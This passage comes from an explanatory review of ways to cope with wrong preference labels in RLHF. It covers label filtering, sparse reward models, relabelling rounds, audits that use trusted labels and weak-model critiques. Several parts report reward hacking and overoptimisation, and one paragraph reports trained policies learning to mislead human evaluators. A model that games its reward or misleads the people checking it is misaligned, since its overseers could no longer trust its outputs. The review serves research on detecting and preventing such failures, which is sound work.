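Filtering also improved the trained policies. On Arena-Hard, a GPT-4 judge compared a policy trained with a filtered version of DPO to one trained with ordinary DPO. With no labels flipped, the filtered policy won 34% of comparisons and lost 28%. With 40% of labels flipped, it won 51% and lost 14%.

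Filtering can also help with errors in human data. Zhang and colleagues fitted a reward model to the half of the HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest average loss and used it to train a policy. On harmlessness prompts, that policy won 64% of comparisons and lost 18%. A policy whose reward model was fitted to all the pairs won 40% and lost 21%.

In the worked example, filtering would remove the wrong evidence, much as a vote among reward models would. Suppose both reward models have fitted the weak labels on pairs of different answers from the reference model. Discarding the 20% of labels that most contradict the scores would then remove every label that ranks A above B, but only some of those that rank B above A.

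Pan and colleagues identify wrong labels by using optimal transport to match labels with the reward model's predictions for similar responses. They leave out the worst matches, up to the estimated share of wrong labels, and train on the rest. They flipped 20% of the labels in a safety dataset, then trained policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO. On three sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, filtering raised a Qwen policy's safety scores from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684.

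These gains came after only 20 training steps, a limit chosen partly to avoid overoptimisation, so they are weak evidence about longer runs. Pan and colleagues argue that real labelling errors depend on the response, but they flipped labels at fixed rates. They concede that the method may fail when wrong labels follow patterns as consistent as those of correct ones, and a labeller's preference for plausible wrong answers is such a pattern.

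*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward model designed to avoid relying on superficial features. The model computes a score as a sum of non-negative factors, and training pushes most of them towards zero. On pairs in which the worse response was longer and better formatted, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.49 to 0.12. That result is more relevant to systematic error than accuracy after random label flips is, because labellers can consistently prefer length. But the model could still rely on a feature that strongly predicts the weak labels, as plausibility does in the worked example.

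They also flipped 10–40% of the labels at random, but measured only the reward model's accuracy in those tests. For PPO, they used a reward model fitted without added noise. People who compared 50 pairs of answers preferred the trained Llama model's answer 51% of the time and the original model's 31%.

The benchmark results are less convincing. The paper reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points for two policies, but averaging the eight scores it lists for each gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2. About two-thirds of the 7.5-point gain comes from a 39-point rise on one trivia test. For the other policy, four of the five alternative methods had a higher average than the paper's method.

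### Fresh labels on the policy's outputs

As the policy changes, developers can label its latest responses and refit the reward model, which can correct errors on responses the reward model had not seen before. In Tien and colleagues' robot-feeding task, for example, anyone comparing a spoon behind the person's head with a successful feeding would see the mistake, so new labels would probably have corrected it. Four rounds of relabelling reduced overoptimisation in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but a reliable gold model supplied the labels.

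A weak labeller who prefers B to A will do so in every round. In the worked example, new labels would therefore produce the same scores. If each round starts from the original reference model with β at 1, the policy gives the right answer 66% of the time after every round. If each round instead treats the latest policy as the new reference model, the result after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(k\,r(y)/\beta\big)$$

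Running $k$ rounds this way is the same as running one round with β divided by $k$, so a penalty that looks safe in each round doesn't limit the total change. The share of right answers over the first five rounds is 66%, 63%, 54%, 44% and 35%, and after ten rounds it is 6%.

Ye and colleagues' DPO runs come closer to this situation, because a weak labeller judged the policy's new responses in each round. Accuracy on maths problems fell slightly with each round. New labels may even be less reliable than old ones if the policy has learned to mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that evaluators made more mistakes on the trained models' outputs than on the initial models' outputs.

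In self-rewarding training, the policy labels its own responses and learns from those labels. If it preferred whichever answer it gives more often, then in the worked example it would reinforce C, the plainly wrong answer, which makes up half of the reference model's output. It would favour the right answer only on prompts where that answer is already the most common. Rahman and colleagues' majority-vote rewards work this way, and they helped models specialised in maths but failed with other models.

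### Trusted labels for auditing

A small set of trusted labels can reveal whether the true reward is falling. Suppose one checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) is right 66% of the time and a later one 50%, as in the worked example at β = 1 and β = 0.29. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a developer needs to mark this many answers from each checkpoint as right or wrong:

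$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.66 \times 0.34 + 0.50 \times 0.50)}{(0.66-0.50)^2} \approx 145$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Distinguishing 66% from 63% would take about 4,000 labels per checkpoint, so a small audit can detect a collapse but can't guide small adjustments to β.

Giving both checkpoints the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the later checkpoint turns right answers wrong on 20% of prompts and wrong answers right on 4%, about 70 prompts are enough to detect the decline. Repeating the test raises the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one when nothing has changed. It is also sensible to keep some trusted labels out of every decision about settings, because repeatedly choosing the best result on one set favours lucky results.

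A systematic error can be easier to find in the reward model than in the labeller. The labeller wrongly prefers B to A 60% of the time, and it takes about 190 such comparisons to distinguish this from guessing. The fitted reward model ranks B above A every time, and guessing would get five such pairs in a row wrong only 3% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest relabelling a random 5% of the data to estimate the noise rate, or about 8,000 pairs for HH-RLHF. But an overall rate can hide differences between types of mistake. In the worked example, the labeller is wrong on 18% of pairs of a right and a wrong answer from the reference model, which combines error rates of 10% on pairs with C and 60% on pairs with B. Breaking down the trusted labels by type of mistake would show this difference.

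Trusted labels can also help developers choose β before they train the policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, for a given prompt, the optimal policy's gain in true reward is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r^*,\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right)$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $r$ is the reward model's score. Both terms use responses from the reference model, so a developer can label a sample of these, weight each by $e^{r/\beta}$ and take the weighted average. In the worked example, this correctly predicts 66% right answers at β = 1 and 6% at β = 0.1.

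The method works only for fairly small changes to the policy. At low β, a few responses receive nearly all the weight, and the effective sample size shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$. At a KL divergence of 10, about 22,000 responses to a prompt would have an effective sample size of at most one. Sampling from the reference model also cannot reveal errors on responses that the reference model almost never gives.

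### Weak models as critics

Trusted labels are hard to get when few people or models can judge the work. Pointing out a possible flaw may be easier than deciding whether a whole answer is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have a weak model criticise a strong model's answer, and the strong model then revises it. For example, the critic can suggest checking a missing condition without knowing the solution.

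On 60 competition maths problems, the weak model solved 40% alone. Its critiques raised the strong model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. In an instruction-following test with a different pair of models, critiques raised the strong model's score from 61.6% to 72.1%. If the revised answers are better on average, developers could use them to replace weak demonstrations, or pair each one with the original answer as a preference label.

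Some of the improvement may come from giving the strong model a second attempt, because the researchers did not test revision without a critique. With 16 attempts per prompt, the strong model met the instructions at least once on 77.8% of prompts without critiques and 90.8% with them. The rate was still 88.0% when the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer wrong, where they could find one. The quality of the critique mattered more on difficult science questions, where the rates were 83.8% without critiques, 90.4% with them and 83.3% with the harmful ones.

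Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to respond without a critique as they would with one. After each round of training, the weak model criticised the strong model's latest answers, so the feedback addressed its current mistakes. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, which required a reliable way to check answers. This training raised average accuracy on instructions from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth, so the developer would still need correct answers to know when to stop.
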